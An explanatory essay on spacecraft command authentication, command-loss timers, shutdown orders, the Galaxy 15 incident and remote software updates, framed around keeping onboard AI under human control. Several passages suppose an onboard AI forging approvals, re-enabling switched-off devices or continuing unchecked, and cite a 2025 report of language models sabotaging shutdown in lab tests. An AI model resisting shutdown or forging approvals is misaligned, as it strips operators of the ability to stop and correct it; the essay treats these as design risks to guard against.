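A craft that stops receiving commands can search for contact, reduce its activity or continue its work alone. Cassini's software reduced activity first and then searched. Voyager's software continues the craft's work while it searches, and after the fourth search it stops searching but continues the work. Restoring the link needs no AI, because the software only has to follow a prepared list of radio and antenna swaps. Designers must decide separately what any AI on board should do while contact is lost.

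When the timer ran out, an AI planner would stop on a craft like Cassini, provided that safe mode suspended it, but would keep running on a craft like Voyager. Continuing without commands is acceptable for the Voyagers because their backup mission is a fixed script that engineers wrote in advance, so they can work out what the probes would be doing in 2029. A planner like Remote Agent's would keep making new plans that nobody had checked. If the transmitter still worked, people could watch it repeat a mistake for years without being able to correct its goals, narrow its permissions or replace its model.

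The length of the timer also matters more with AI on board. With a six-week timer, an AI could keep working for six weeks after the last time people could correct it. That may be fine if the AI only chooses which rocks to photograph, but it is a long time if the AI can use up fuel or change the craft's orbit. A shorter timer would limit the harm, but it would also stop an AI that was working properly during ordinary antenna outages.

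A recent command is weak evidence that anyone is supervising the AI. The mistaken commands of July 2023 were valid, so they would have reset Voyager 2's timer. A routine weekly command also resets it, even if nobody has looked at the telemetry. Conversely, during the 2025 pause, engineers could send no commands for months, but they could still receive data through other antennas and follow what the probes were doing.

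## Proving that a command is genuine

Safe mode, command-loss timers and advance approval all depend on a craft obeying only its operators. A receiver can't tell from a radio signal who sent it, so operators attach cryptographic proof that the command came from someone holding the right key, a secret number, and that nobody altered it on the way. This is called authentication. The main international standard comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members include the American, European, Chinese and Russian space agencies. A draft of the standard, *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), warns that without authentication somebody other than its operators might upload commands or software to a spacecraft.

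Encryption scrambles a message so that only a key holder can read it, but it doesn't prove who sent the message. If encryption is used alone, someone may be able to substitute altered data.

A third protection guards against replays, in which someone records a genuine command and sends it again. If operators command a ten-second engine burn, a recording of that command still carries valid proof, and a craft that kept no record of the first command would fire its engine again. The European Space Agency's *Anti-replay protection mechanisms* (2023) recommends techniques such as sequence numbers, timestamps and unique identifiers, which make every message different from the last.

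Civil missions were slow to adopt common protection. Fischer, Aguilar-Sanchez and colleagues report in *Finalizing the CCSDS Space-Data Link Layer Security Protocol* that civil space links at the time either had no security or used an operator's own design. Some commercial operators relied on keeping their protocols secret, which *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform* describes as a mistake. CCSDS published its Space Data Link Security protocol in 2015 and added procedures for managing keys in 2020. CCSDS rules required at least two independently built versions to work together before publication, and ESA, NASA and the French agency CNES each built one. Some of their tests required the receiving end to detect altered, replayed and out-of-sequence commands.

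### One command from Earth to the craft

CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a guide to the standard, explains the protocol's baseline settings. Suppose operators using those settings want to switch on a heater:

1. Engineers store the same secret key at the control centre and on the craft, usually before launch.
2. The control centre puts the command in a frame, the block of data that the radio link carries. It adds an index, which tells the craft which key and settings to use, and the next sequence number, say 1,001.
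3. It runs the key and the frame's contents through a published algorithm to produce an authentication code, and attaches the code to the end of the frame.
4. A ground station transmits the frame. The station doesn't need the key.
5. The craft checks the frame for transmission errors, looks up the index and calculates the code again with its own copy of the key.
6. It compares its code with the one it received, and the sequence number with the last one it accepted.
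7. If both checks succeed, the craft stores 1,001 as the latest number and passes the command on. Otherwise it discards the frame and reports the failure.

The calculation in steps 3 and 5 is

code = F(key, channel, index, sequence number, command)

The channel identifies which stream of data within the radio link the frame belongs to. F is an algorithm called AES-CMAC, which mixes its inputs so thoroughly that a change to any of them produces an unrelated code. If someone changes "heater on" to "heater off", the codes won't match. If someone sends a recording of the original frame, the code is right, but 1,001 is no longer higher than the stored number. Changing the number to 1,002 doesn't help because the code depends on the number too.

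| Item | Baseline length | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key | 256 bits | Stays secret at both ends; the frame never contains it |
| Index | 16 bits | Selects the key and settings |
| Sequence number | 32 bits | Exposes replays; allows about 4.3 billion frames before it starts again |
| Authentication code | 128 bits | Shows that the sender had the key and that the contents are unaltered |

The last three items add 22 bytes to each frame. Cassini first received commands in safe mode at 7.8 bits per second, and at that rate the extra bytes would take about 23 seconds to send. At its faster rate of 250 bits per second, they would take 0.7 seconds.

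The baseline for commands includes authentication but not encryption, because CCSDS considers authentication the most valuable protection for them. The baseline for telemetry includes both. Operators need to trust telemetry too, because false measurements could lead them to send a harmful command that passes every check.

Secure connections on the internet usually begin with an exchange in which the two computers agree on settings. CCSDS left this exchange out because contacts can be too short and distances too great. At Mars, one exchange could take 44 minutes. Instead, the control centre and the craft store matching settings in advance, and the control centre keeps full authority over them.

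### Why the code is so long

CCSDS advises against a limit on failed codes like the one a cash machine puts on wrong PINs. If a craft stopped accepting commands after a few bad codes, any outsider could lock out its owner. CCSDS relies instead on codes that are too long to guess.

The guide assumes that someone sends 64 guesses per second for 48 hours, the longest it expects a key to stay in use. That makes 11,059,200 guesses. With a 128-bit code, the chance that any of them is right is

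11,059,200 / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

Even a 64-bit code would reduce the chance of a lucky guess to about 6 in 10 trillion. Engineers had already made it extremely rare for a transmission error to get past the craft's other checks, and CCSDS chose the longer code so that a lucky guess would be no more likely than such an error.

The key has to withstand far more guesses than the code, because someone who has recorded a genuine command can test keys on their own computers without waiting for the craft to respond. CCSDS originally set the baseline key at 128 bits, the same length as the code, and considered that enough against ordinary computers. It later doubled the key to 256 bits because a quantum computer could in principle search 2¹²⁸ keys in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps.

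### What delivery checks establish

Spacecraft checked incoming commands for errors long before they authenticated them. One check uses a public formula to calculate a short number from the contents of a command frame, then compares it with the number sent in the frame. If radio noise damages the frame, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, but anyone who writes a false frame can calculate the right number for it. Another procedure, COP-1, makes sure that frames arrive in order and requests any that are missing, but it doesn't require a secret either. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (NASA-STD-1006A, 2022) recommends COP-1 for all missions that use CCSDS protocols but states that it isn't enough by itself to protect commands.

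The two kinds of check can also interfere with each other. The craft has to run COP-1 first, because if authentication came first, it would reject retransmitted frames as replays and record ordinary radio noise as a security problem. This order leaves COP-1's own control messages unauthenticated, and CCSDS accepts the risk that false ones could disrupt a session. They couldn't command the craft, and operators can restore service by resetting the procedure. The protocol also doesn't defend against jamming, which has to be countered with different radio techniques.

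Genuine commands can fail the replay check too. Suppose noise damages frame 1,002, and operators send an urgent command in frame 1,003, bypassing COP-1, before the control centre resends 1,002. The craft accepts 1,003. When the resent 1,002 arrives, its number is too low, so the craft rejects it as a security failure. CCSDS therefore advises against sending frames that bypass COP-1 on a channel where ordinary commands are still awaiting acceptance.

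### NASA's requirements

The NASA standard applies to all the agency's programmes and projects. Its main requirement is to encrypt the whole command path, from the first transmission at the operations centre until the craft receives and carries out the command. Each leg may use a different method. If the main command link uses encryption, any backup link must at least use authentication, so that operators can still reach a craft in trouble without letting others command it.

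Projects must also keep sensitive details of the command link confidential. These can include how they handle keys and the exact form of critical commands, such as hardware commands, which a craft's electronics carry out without the flight software. Operations centres must report unexplained interference. They must also train staff to report it, partly because operators can easily miss an intrusion if they don't know what to look for. According to the guidance, this training should take place at least once a year.

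A mission could apparently meet the main requirement with encryption alone, although CCSDS warns that encryption without authentication can give a false sense of security. NASA advises missions to use both as far as possible. The rule for backup links makes authentication compulsory, so it is stricter in this respect than the rule for the main link.

Projects can adapt the requirements with formal approval. Smaller, higher-risk missions without propulsion may use authentication without encryption, presumably because a hijacker couldn't steer one toward another satellite. Deep-space missions may limit the controls on the radio link only if the threat to the link is low and the controls would significantly burden operations or the mission's success. NASA counts anything more than 2 million kilometres from Earth as deep space, which includes every Mars mission but no lunar one.

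The threat to a distant spacecraft's command link is often low because few transmitters can reach it. Voyager 2, for example, can receive commands only from the 70-metre antenna in Canberra. Distance doesn't protect the ground segment, though, because anyone who gained control of that antenna or the computers behind it would have a transmitter that can reach the spacecraft.

### When the owner fails the check

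Strict authentication can itself cause operators to lose a craft. CCSDS describes three emergencies in which operators may be unable to command a craft that still receives their signals. Radiation or a malfunction may corrupt the keys in its memory. The sequence numbers on the ground and on board may drift too far apart. The craft may also be tumbling or have a broken transmitter, so that operators have to send commands without finding out whether it accepts them.

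The craft accepts a command only if its number is above the last accepted number by no more than a set amount, called the window. The window allows for lost frames, but if too many are lost in a row, the craft will reject genuine commands. Suppose the last number it accepted was 1,000 and its window is 50. If its receiver then fails and it misses 50 commands, the next command will be numbered 1,051. The command-loss timer may by then have switched to a working receiver, but the craft will still reject the command. If rejected commands don't reset the timer, the craft will keep swapping working radio units.

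Distance makes such a rejection slow to correct. In the earlier Mars example, operators would have learned of the rejection 28 hours after the fault, and a corrected command would have arrived after 36 hours and 20 minutes at the earliest.

CCSDS recommends that operators keep a spare set of keys and settings, called a recovery association, for emergencies only. The craft stores it separately, in memory that survives a power failure and that no command can erase. Operators can use it to reset a sequence number or upload new keys while the craft still rejects commands from anyone else.

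Spaceflight projects often ask for a clear mode, in which the craft accepts commands without any cryptographic check. CCSDS advises against it on security grounds, but says it may be justified on a civil mission that is more likely to lose its craft to a broken command link than to an intruder. Either a command from the ground or the craft's fault protection could turn the mode on. The 2021 draft warns that the conditions for turning it on could introduce major vulnerabilities.

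The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems, takes the opposite position. Its template security requirements prohibit any mode that disables cryptography on the command link. Authentication and encryption must stay on even when a spacecraft enters a safe state after a cyberattack.

| Guidance | Normal commands | Emergency or backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
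| CCSDS | Authentication in the baseline; encryption optional | Spare keys and settings; clear mode possible but discouraged |
| NASA | Encryption required; authentication recommended | At least authentication |
| Aerospace Corporation | Authentication and encryption | No unprotected mode |

The strict position is more convincing for a satellite in low Earth orbit, which many transmitters can reach. Spare keys solve most of the problems that make a clear mode attractive. They don't help if the electronics that check the codes fail, but a second unit, which the Aerospace Corporation requires, can take over. The case for a clear mode is stronger for an ageing deep-space probe with no spare unit, where a hardware failure is much more likely than an intruder with a giant antenna.

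Onboard AI makes both forged commands and lockouts more dangerous. On a craft that plans its own activities, a single forged message could replace the goals from which the software generates thousands of commands. Operators who are locked out can't correct a bad goal. A mission with such a planner therefore has more reason than most to pay for spare keys and test them before launch.

### Interference with civil satellites

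The best-known public case involves two American Earth-observation satellites, Landsat-7 and Terra. In October 2011, journalists obtained a draft report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to eWeek, the draft described interference with Landsat-7 for at least 12 minutes in October 2007 and again in July 2008, and with Terra for two minutes in June 2008 and nine in October 2008.

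Earth Imaging Journal's *NASA Earth Observation Satellites Hacked by China?* reports that, according to the draft, the intruders completed every step needed to command Terra. They sent no commands. Via Satellite (2011) reports that they gained this ability once, while *China suspect in US satellite interference* (2011) reports that they gained it twice. The draft linked the events to a commercially operated ground station, which Redmondmag's *China Asserts No Involvement in US Satellite Hacks* (2011) places in Norway.

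The commission suspected the Chinese military, and China denied it, but the evidence about who was responsible was weak. General Robert Kehler, who led the US military's space operations, called what he had seen "inconclusive" (atesmeh, 2011, *U.S. commander cannot pin down satellite anomaly*). Grego (2011), in *Hacked Satellites?*, pointed out that much of Landsat's data was free and that China had operated a ground station to help collect it. The final report said only that the interference was "apparently consistent with the cyber exploitation of their control facility" (quoted in SpaceRef, 2011, *2011 Report to Congress*).

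If the intruders came through a ground station, the CCSDS design would have been a strong defence. It keeps the keys at the control centre and on the craft, so a station in between can pass on valid commands but can't create them. If the intruders had reached the control centre, its equipment might have attached a valid code to whatever they sent.

NASA's standard cites other, unnamed incidents on the command links of civil missions. It also cites experiments on NASA's own spacecraft at the end of their missions, which showed that spacecraft without encryption or authentication were particularly vulnerable.

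Many small satellites use ready-made radio modules, which can have poor security. *SatBleed* (2026) examined three. None separated users' data from the commands that manage the radio or required separate authentication for those commands. Someone with access only to the data traffic could therefore take control of the radio. If the satellite had no other radio, its operators could then lose contact with it. Two of the three modules also could not check at start-up that their software was intact. CYSAT, a news service on space security, said 28 missions were at risk.

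Cryptography listed in a product's specifications may not work as intended. One module's software treated its cryptographic operations as successful without checking for errors. The missing check might rarely matter on Earth, but in orbit radiation can disrupt a program halfway through a calculation.

Attackers' attempts to command satellites are hard to count. *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) reports 407 cyber operations against the space sector that year, based on a search of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. The total doesn't show how many targeted a satellite's command link, and it leaves out any that neither attackers nor victims made public.

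### What a valid code leaves open

A valid authentication code shows that the sender had the key. At best, this identifies a control centre, and usually no particular person there. The craft holds the same key, so the code can't prove to an outsider whether the craft or the control centre produced it, and CCSDS chose not to include that kind of proof. To find out who sent a harmful command, investigators need the control centre's own records.

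The code also doesn't show whether the command is sensible. Voyager 2's real operators sent the command that turned its antenna away from Earth in 2023. Other safeguards have to catch such mistakes. The Aerospace Corporation requires a craft to accept hazardous commands only after certain conditions hold, and to demand two separate authentications for any command with irreversible consequences. If two people hold the two keys, one mistaken or dishonest operator can't send such a command alone.

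AI on the ground widens this gap. If the assistant that Campanelli and Hiebl designed sent a command without waiting for the operator's confirmation, equipment further along the path would still attach the code as usual, and the satellite could not detect that the approval was missing.

Commands that an onboard AI generates never cross the radio link, so the CCSDS protocol doesn't check them. When Remote Agent ordered Deep Space 1 to start its engine, the order passed from one program to another inside the craft. Designers who want human approval for certain actions could add a gate that blocks those commands from reaching the engine or other equipment until an approval has arrived from Earth and passed the authentication check.

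Such a gate works only if the AI can't forge the approval. With a shared key, any program that can read the craft's copy can produce valid codes as well as check them. The Aerospace Corporation therefore requires designers to handle keys outside the onboard software and prevent that software from reading them. The 2021 draft also permits digital signatures, which reduce the problem because the craft needs only a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

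Operators of a distant craft would have to send many of these approvals before contact ends. Each would need to specify the action, the conditions under which it is allowed and when the approval expires. Otherwise the craft could act on a genuine approval weeks later, in circumstances its operators never considered.

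## Ordering a remote system to shut down

A command to shut down can mean four different things: stopping an AI program, cutting power to the computer that runs it, turning off the craft's transmitter, or retiring the whole craft.

| Order | Who can give it | Usual route | Can people undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the AI program | Operators; fault protection; a runtime monitor | A command to the flight software, which ends the program | Yes, by restarting the program |
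| Cut power to the AI's computer | Operators; fault protection | A command to a power switch, either through the flight software or directly | Yes, if the craft can still receive commands, though the computer loses any unsaved data |
| Silence the transmitter | Operators, sometimes because a regulator requires it; a timer | A command to the radio, or a countdown on board | Yes, if the receiver still works |
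| Retire the craft | Operators, under the terms of their licence | A series of commands that move the craft and then remove its stored energy | Generally no |

### What each order leaves running

Stopping the AI program disturbs the craft least. On Deep Space 1, a single command could stop Remote Agent and leave the ordinary flight software in control. But if the computer later restarts and its start-up list still includes the AI, the AI resumes without an order. ECSS requires a function to stay off once operators have switched it off, but only in normal operation, and a restart after a fault may not count as normal. Designers can keep the AI from resuming by storing the "off" setting in memory that survives a loss of power.

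Cutting the power to the computer an AI runs on stops the AI even if it has stopped responding. If the AI has its own computer, the craft loses only what the AI was doing. If it shares the main computer with the flight software, the craft also loses the programs that point its antenna and handle its commands, and a backup computer has to take over.

Ordering a craft to turn off its transmitter does not stop its AI. The craft could go on replanning and firing its engine while operators received no telemetry, and an orbital data centre could likewise keep computing. Silence is also poor evidence that the craft obeyed, because a craft that has broken down is silent too.

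### Hardware commands

An ordinary command reaches the craft's receiver, passes through electronics that extract it from the radio signal, and goes to the flight software. The software interprets it and sends instructions to the right piece of equipment. If the software has frozen, the command has no effect.

A hardware command, also called a backup or firecode command, bypasses the software. NASA defines it as a command that the craft's electronics extract from the signal, send to a specific location and carry out on receipt. The destination might be a relay that switches a computer's power off and on. Each command typically needs its own circuit, so designers reserve them for the few actions that could rescue a craft, such as restarting the main computer or switching to the backup computer.

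The advantage is larger than ordinary failure rates suggest. Suppose the flight software fails to handle commands on only one day in a thousand. Operators don't need an emergency stop on an average day, though. They need it when something on board is already misbehaving, and the same fault may have disabled the software that handles the stop. If that is true in half of such emergencies, a stop through the software fails 50% of the time when it matters. A hardware stop that fails 1% of the time, whatever the software is doing, is 50 times more reliable. If operators can try both, and the two fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that neither works is

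0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The International Amateur Radio Union, whose members build and operate small satellites as a hobby, likewise says that good engineering practice requires the system that turns off a transmitter to work independently of all other systems (IARU, 2019).

Hardware commands have their own drawbacks. Flight software can reject an ordinary command that arrives at a bad moment, such as an order to restart the computer during an engine burn, but a hardware command takes effect unless designers have built a safeguard into the circuit. Hardware commands also arrive no sooner than other commands, so designers can let an onboard monitor operate the same switch in emergencies that develop too quickly for a remote command to arrive in time.

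The shutdown mechanism's independence from the AI software also matters because the software might interfere with a shutdown. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in laboratory tests, in some cases after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. There appears to be no public report of an AI doing this on a spacecraft, undersea vehicle or polar station.

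An onboard AI could undo a shutdown for a much more ordinary reason. Engineers build planners such as Remote Agent to work around equipment failures. If operators cut power to a device and the planner has no record that they did so on purpose, it may treat the loss as a fault and switch the device back on, as its designers would want after a real fault. The remedy is to give the planner no control over the switches that people use to stop it, including the switch for its own computer.

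### The duty to stop transmitting

International law on remote shutdown covers only the radio transmitter. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, maintains a treaty called the Radio Regulations. Provision 22.1, in the article *Space services*, requires space stations to have devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand", meaning by a command sent by radio, whenever the regulations require them to stop. A space station here is the radio equipment on a spacecraft, crewed or uncrewed.

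The provision does not require the device to be independent of the flight software, and it does not address what the craft's computers do once the radio is off. In January 2003, the ITU sent governments a circular, *Cessation of emissions*, to remind them of the provision. It warned that designers might not be systematically including the device, and that without one, operators could not pause a satellite's transmissions to reduce interference.

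The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the country's commercial satellites, words its requirement differently. In July 2026 it adopted a new set of rules, Part 100, to replace the existing Part 25. FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) requires both satellites and ground stations to be able to stop transmitting through "appropriate devices" that ensure "definite cessation of emissions". It gives battery life, timing devices and ground command as examples. The corresponding rule in Part 25, Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions*, has the same wording but applies only to satellites.

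A small satellite whose battery will certainly fail within a year could arguably satisfy the American requirement for "definite" cessation, even if it could not obey a command to stop. It would not satisfy the ITU's requirement for "immediate" cessation. However, a timer or a dying battery still works when the satellite can no longer receive commands, a case the ITU's wording does not cover. A satellite that can obey a stop command and also has a timer is better protected than one that only minimally meets either rule.

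Under the new rules, the operator keeps the power to stop a satellite's transmissions, and nobody may transmit to the satellite without authorisation from its control centre. If others suspect the satellite of causing harmful interference, the operator must take reasonable steps to find out whether it is the source and, if so, do everything necessary to resolve the problem. Before operations begin, the licensee must give the FCC contact details for the people who handle urgent interference. The FCC also requires a contact for avoiding collisions, available at all hours and with authority to make operational decisions. These rules shorten h, the time people take to respond, but they cannot help an operator whose commands no longer work.

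### Retiring a craft for good

A dead satellite can still explode if it has fuel, pressurised gas or a charged battery on board, and the fragments can hit other satellites. Operators therefore finish a mission with passivation, the removal of stored energy. Under Part 100, a licensee must vent leftover propellant, discharge the batteries, relieve pressure vessels or take other suitable measures once the craft completes its mission.

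Operators have to move the craft first, because it can't manoeuvre once its tanks are empty. A geostationary satellite, which circles above the equator once a day and so stays over the same place on Earth, must end up in a higher orbit, away from working satellites. The FCC sets the minimum altitude of the lowest point of that orbit at

36,021 km + 1,000 × C × A/m

where A/m is the satellite's area in square metres divided by its mass in kilograms, and C describes how strongly sunlight pushes on it. The second term is needed because that push slowly changes the shape of the orbit, especially for a large, light satellite. For a satellite of 2,000 kg with an area of 40 m² and a C of 1.5, the term adds 30 km. The minimum is then 36,051 km, about 265 km above the geostationary orbit.

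A satellite in low Earth orbit can burn up in the atmosphere. If its operator plans an uncontrolled re-entry, the satellite must re-enter as soon as practicable and within five years of the mission's end. For a satellite that can dodge collisions, the FCC counts the mission as over when the satellite loses that ability.

Passivation also requires operators to disable many of the safeguards that kept the craft running. Otherwise, fault protection could respond to the falling battery voltage, and the command-loss timer could turn the transmitter back on. Unless operators have disconnected the solar panels, they will recharge a flat battery the next time they face the Sun.

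The FCC excuses licensees from passivation when technical failures beyond their control prevent it. This exception is unavoidable because every step of passivation requires a craft that can carry out commands. As a result, the craft most likely to need a permanent shutdown may be the ones that can't receive the order.

### Galaxy 15

The best-known example of a satellite that nobody could shut down is Galaxy 15, which Intelsat operated in geostationary orbit for communications. It relayed television to North American customers and carried equipment for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It stopped responding to commands at 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, according to Intelsat reports cited in *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010).

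The satellite otherwise kept working. The Space Review reports that Intelsat did not at first consider the fault especially serious, because customers still had their service. The company sent a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, to take over the position and the customers.

Without commands, Galaxy 15 began to drift along the geostationary orbit towards its neighbours. The gravity of the Sun, the Moon and the uneven Earth slowly pulls satellites in this orbit out of position, and operators correct this by commanding their thrusters. The FCC's rules normally require such satellites to stay within 0.05 degrees of their assigned longitude, or about 37 km either way.

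As it drifted, Galaxy 15 was a radio hazard as well as a collision hazard, because it retransmitted any broadcast it picked up in C-band, a range of frequencies that many television satellites share. Those satellites can use the same frequencies because they are far enough apart for a dish on the ground to aim at only one of them. When Galaxy 15 came close to another C-band satellite, it could pick up the signals meant for that satellite and send a second, unwanted copy back to Earth.

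Intelsat tried to shut the satellite down before it reached the position of another satellite, AMC-11, but the attempt failed, Space News reported at the time. Intelsat had no other specific method ready but said it would keep looking for one. It also worked with other operators and customers to limit the disruption.

Galaxy 15 was expected to lose power on its own. It used spinning momentum wheels to keep its antennas pointed at Earth and its solar panels at the Sun. The wheels absorb the small forces that would otherwise turn the satellite, but they can spin only so fast, and without periodic commands from the ground they would eventually reach their limit. The satellite would then turn away from Earth and the Sun, and its battery would run down. *Space Security 2011* (2011) reports that Intelsat first predicted the loss of pointing for late July or early August, then revised the date repeatedly.

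Galaxy 15 was still transmitting in December. Between the 4th and the 18th it drifted past SES-1, a satellite that relayed data from several American weather satellites to the US National Weather Service. On 6 December, its interference briefly interrupted that data, according to Secure World Foundation (2011), an organisation that promotes the safe use of space.

The battery ran out on 23 December, 262 days after the fault. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* explains that the loss of power reset the satellite's command unit, as its designers had intended. Galaxy 15 soon began accepting commands and sending telemetry. Engineers put it into safe mode, where it no longer threatened to interfere with other satellites, and prepared to load updated command software. *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) describes how the satellite had by then drifted for nearly nine months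 through the part of the orbit that serves the Americas. Intelsat later moved it to 93 degrees west for tests and hoped to return it to service.

### Why the ability to order a stop was not enough

Before 5 April, Intelsat could have silenced Galaxy 15 with a command, but that ability depended on the equipment that failed. Toby Nassif, who ran Intelsat's satellite engineering, attributed the loss of control to an apparent problem in the firmware (built-in low-level software) of the telemetry and command systems, according to NextTV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. A hardware command might also have failed if it had to pass through the same faulty unit, because a route that is independent of the flight software can still share a receiver, decoder or power supply with the rest of the spacecraft.

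Galaxy 15 eventually stopped transmitting when its battery ran down, so it arguably had one of the devices on the FCC's list. But a satellite's battery lasts as long as working solar panels face the Sun. Intelsat could not choose when Galaxy 15's panels would stop facing the Sun, and its first estimate was wrong by almost five months.

Control returned when the command unit reset, which required no command from Earth. A separate hardware timer that briefly cut power to the unit after ten days without a valid command might have restored control in April, before the satellite reached any of its neighbours. The timer would have had to run outside the faulty firmware, and automatic restarts carry their own risks, as STEREO-B's loss showed.

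The same reset could be a problem if people had deliberately stopped the craft's AI, because a power failure months later could restart the AI along with its computer.

### The danger of making shutdown easy

The case of Galaxy 15 supports giving operators more ways to stop a satellite, but each one also adds a way to lose it. In 2023, operators accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth, a mistake the probe would have corrected by itself within three months. It could not have reversed a mistaken command to vent its remaining fuel. An intruder could do the same damage deliberately with only a few seconds' control of the command link.

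NASA's *HR-43* requires people to be able to control a crewed spacecraft remotely when this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. It also calls for safeguards against mistaken commands, unauthorised access and remote commands that would create hazardous conditions. In one of its examples, a ground team uses remote control to prevent a shutdown, by overriding an automatic abort that faulty sensor data has triggered.

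Whether a permanent stop should be easy to order depends on a comparison:

n × H > m × V

The expected benefit of a permanent stop that is easy to trigger is nH, where n is the chance that the craft will need a permanent stop that a temporary one can't replace, and H is the harm the permanent stop would prevent. The expected loss is mV, where m is the chance that someone triggers the stop by mistake or in an attack, and V is the value of the mission that would be lost. Suppose a $500 million satellite has a 0.5% chance of a false shutdown and a 0.1% chance of needing the permanent stop to prevent $1 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $1 million and the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the stop does more harm than good.

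If requiring a second person to approve the command cut the chance of a false shutdown to 0.05%, the expected loss would fall to $250,000 and the permanent stop would be worth having. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate n well for an onboard AI, since there is no record of one that needed a permanent stop. But the delay from a second approval does little harm in most cases, because retiring a craft is rarely urgent. Stopping a program or silencing a transmitter can be urgent, but people can usually reverse those orders.

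It makes sense to let one operator or an onboard monitor give reversible shutdown orders immediately, but to require two people and a deliberate delay for an irreversible one. If operators suspect a craft's AI, they could cut power to the AI's computer first and decide about the rest of the craft later. This works only if the craft can operate without that computer, which designers have to arrange before launch.

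A shutdown that looks reversible can become permanent if it lasts too long. An AI's computer may help keep the equipment around it warm, as the Voyagers' instruments do, so cutting its power could freeze a fuel line or a battery before anyone had finished investigating. Designers can fit a replacement heater that comes on when the computer goes off. Cassini's software switched on such a heater for one of the spacecraft's instruments.

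Operators can find such problems by rehearsing the shutdown early in the mission, when the craft is healthy and contact windows are frequent. The rehearsal should include the restart, since a shutdown that has never been reversed in flight may be permanent. Operators also have to decide how late in a mission they can safely repeat the rehearsal. STEREO-B was almost eight years old when operators lost contact with it after its test.

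## Changing software and AI models from a distance

Operators who stop faulty software on a distant craft usually have to change it before they restart it. A bad change can cut off contact, so spacecraft teams build the new version, test it on a ground copy of the craft, send it in pieces and check that it arrived intact. The craft stores it beside the old version. Operators then activate it, watch the results and switch back if something is wrong.

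### Curiosity's 2023 update

NASA's Curiosity rover did no science on Mars from 3 to 7 April 2023 while its team installed new flight software called R13, according to JPL's *NASA’s Curiosity Mars Rover Gets a Major Software Upgrade* (2023). The team had first proposed the update seven years earlier.

*Six Years and 184 Tickets* (Holloway, Denison and colleagues) describes three ways to change the Curiosity rover's software. A hot patch alters the program in working memory, so the rover must reapply it each time its computer starts. A cold patch makes the same kind of change permanently, and a full update replaces the whole program. Patches are quicker to produce than full updates, but they accumulate. By October 2022 Curiosity had received 13 hot patches and installed them more than 57,000 times. If each of the 13 could be on or off, there would be 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and engineers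 would have to test every one they meant to use. The R13 update merged many of the existing patches into a single program.

| Step | What the team did for R13 | Who had to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose | Considered 184 changes and made 109: 56 bug fixes and 53 new features | The mission's change control board |
| Build | 27 developers wrote the code and tests for each change | Other developers, who reviewed both |
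| Test each change | Nearly two years of tests, to May 2022 | Reviewers from operations, flight software, quality assurance and other teams |
| Test the whole | 62 shifts to check that existing functions still worked | A certification review on 29 September 2022 |
| Send and install | Sent about 50 files, then installed the program in four stages | The operations team, through commands from Earth |

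JPL's announcement mentions about 180 changes, apparently including the 75 that the team considered but did not make.

The engineers had three kinds of rover copy for testing on Earth. A simulation on ordinary computers was the easiest to use but the least like the rover. A laboratory bench had real flight electronics and simulated motors. The best copy was a nearly complete second rover. For 15 months of the tests, it had only one of its two main computers because Perseverance's team had borrowed the other, and a failed camera left it without stereo vision for about five months. Reviewers had to decide which tests would still give valid results.

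The finished program was almost 22 MB. Curiosity has four memory areas that can each hold a complete copy, arranged in two pairs. The rover can start only from the active pair, and only a command from Earth can make the other pair active. The installation plan used this arrangement to keep the old version available:

| Stage | What the team does | Version that starts first | Fallback if it fails to start |
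| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stores the new and old versions side by side in the inactive pair | Old | Old |
| 2 | Loads the new version into working memory and restarts | New | Old |
| 3 | Makes the pair with both versions active | New | Old |
| 4 | Replaces the old version in that pair | New | New |

Until the fourth stage, the rover could return to the old version without help from Earth. This matters because a rover whose new software can't start may be unable to receive a repair. Hot patches have a similar safeguard. Curiosity does not apply them when it starts in safe mode, so a fault caused by one should disappear.

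Where R13 changed the format of a module's settings, the first start would reset them to their defaults, so the engineers reviewed the defaults and replaced the dangerous ones. They also had to revise stored command sequences and operating rules written for the old version.

### Falling back after a successful start

A computer can easily detect when new software fails to start. But the software may also start normally and then point the antenna the wrong way, so the craft needs another trigger for restoring the previous version.

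Voyager 1's team used a time limit in 2002, when it switched the probe to backup equipment for sensing its orientation. Nobody had tested that equipment since 1980, and a fault in it could have turned the antenna away from Earth. Signals took nearly 12 hours each way. JPL reports that the engineers first programmed a temporary switch to the backup that would reverse automatically. During this trial, the backup equipment unexpectedly locked onto the Sun. For the final switch nine days later, the engineers used gyroscopes to hold the probe steady.

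The same method works for software. The craft runs the new version for a fixed period, then returns to the old one unless operators confirm the change. The period has to be longer than T, the time a human response takes, or the craft will undo good updates before anyone can confirm them. It also has to be shorter than the time a bad update would take to cause irreversible harm.

### Repairing Voyager 1 around failed memory

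Voyager 1's data became unreadable on 14 November 2023 because of a fault in the computer that packages science and engineering data for transmission. The probe had no backup. According to Matsumoto, half of that computer's memory had already failed during the planetary flybys.

The probe was still receiving commands, so in early March 2024 the team had it send back the contents of the computer's memory and found that about 3% was corrupted. NASA (2024) reports that a single chip had stopped working and that no other part of the memory had room for all of the chip's code. The engineers therefore split the code, stored the parts in different places, and adjusted them to work together. They also had to update every reference to the old locations in the rest of the program.

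The engineers moved the code for engineering data first, on 18 April. A signal took 22.5 hours each way, and on 20 April the team received readable information about the probe's health for the first time in five months. Moving this code first let them check on the probe while they moved the rest.

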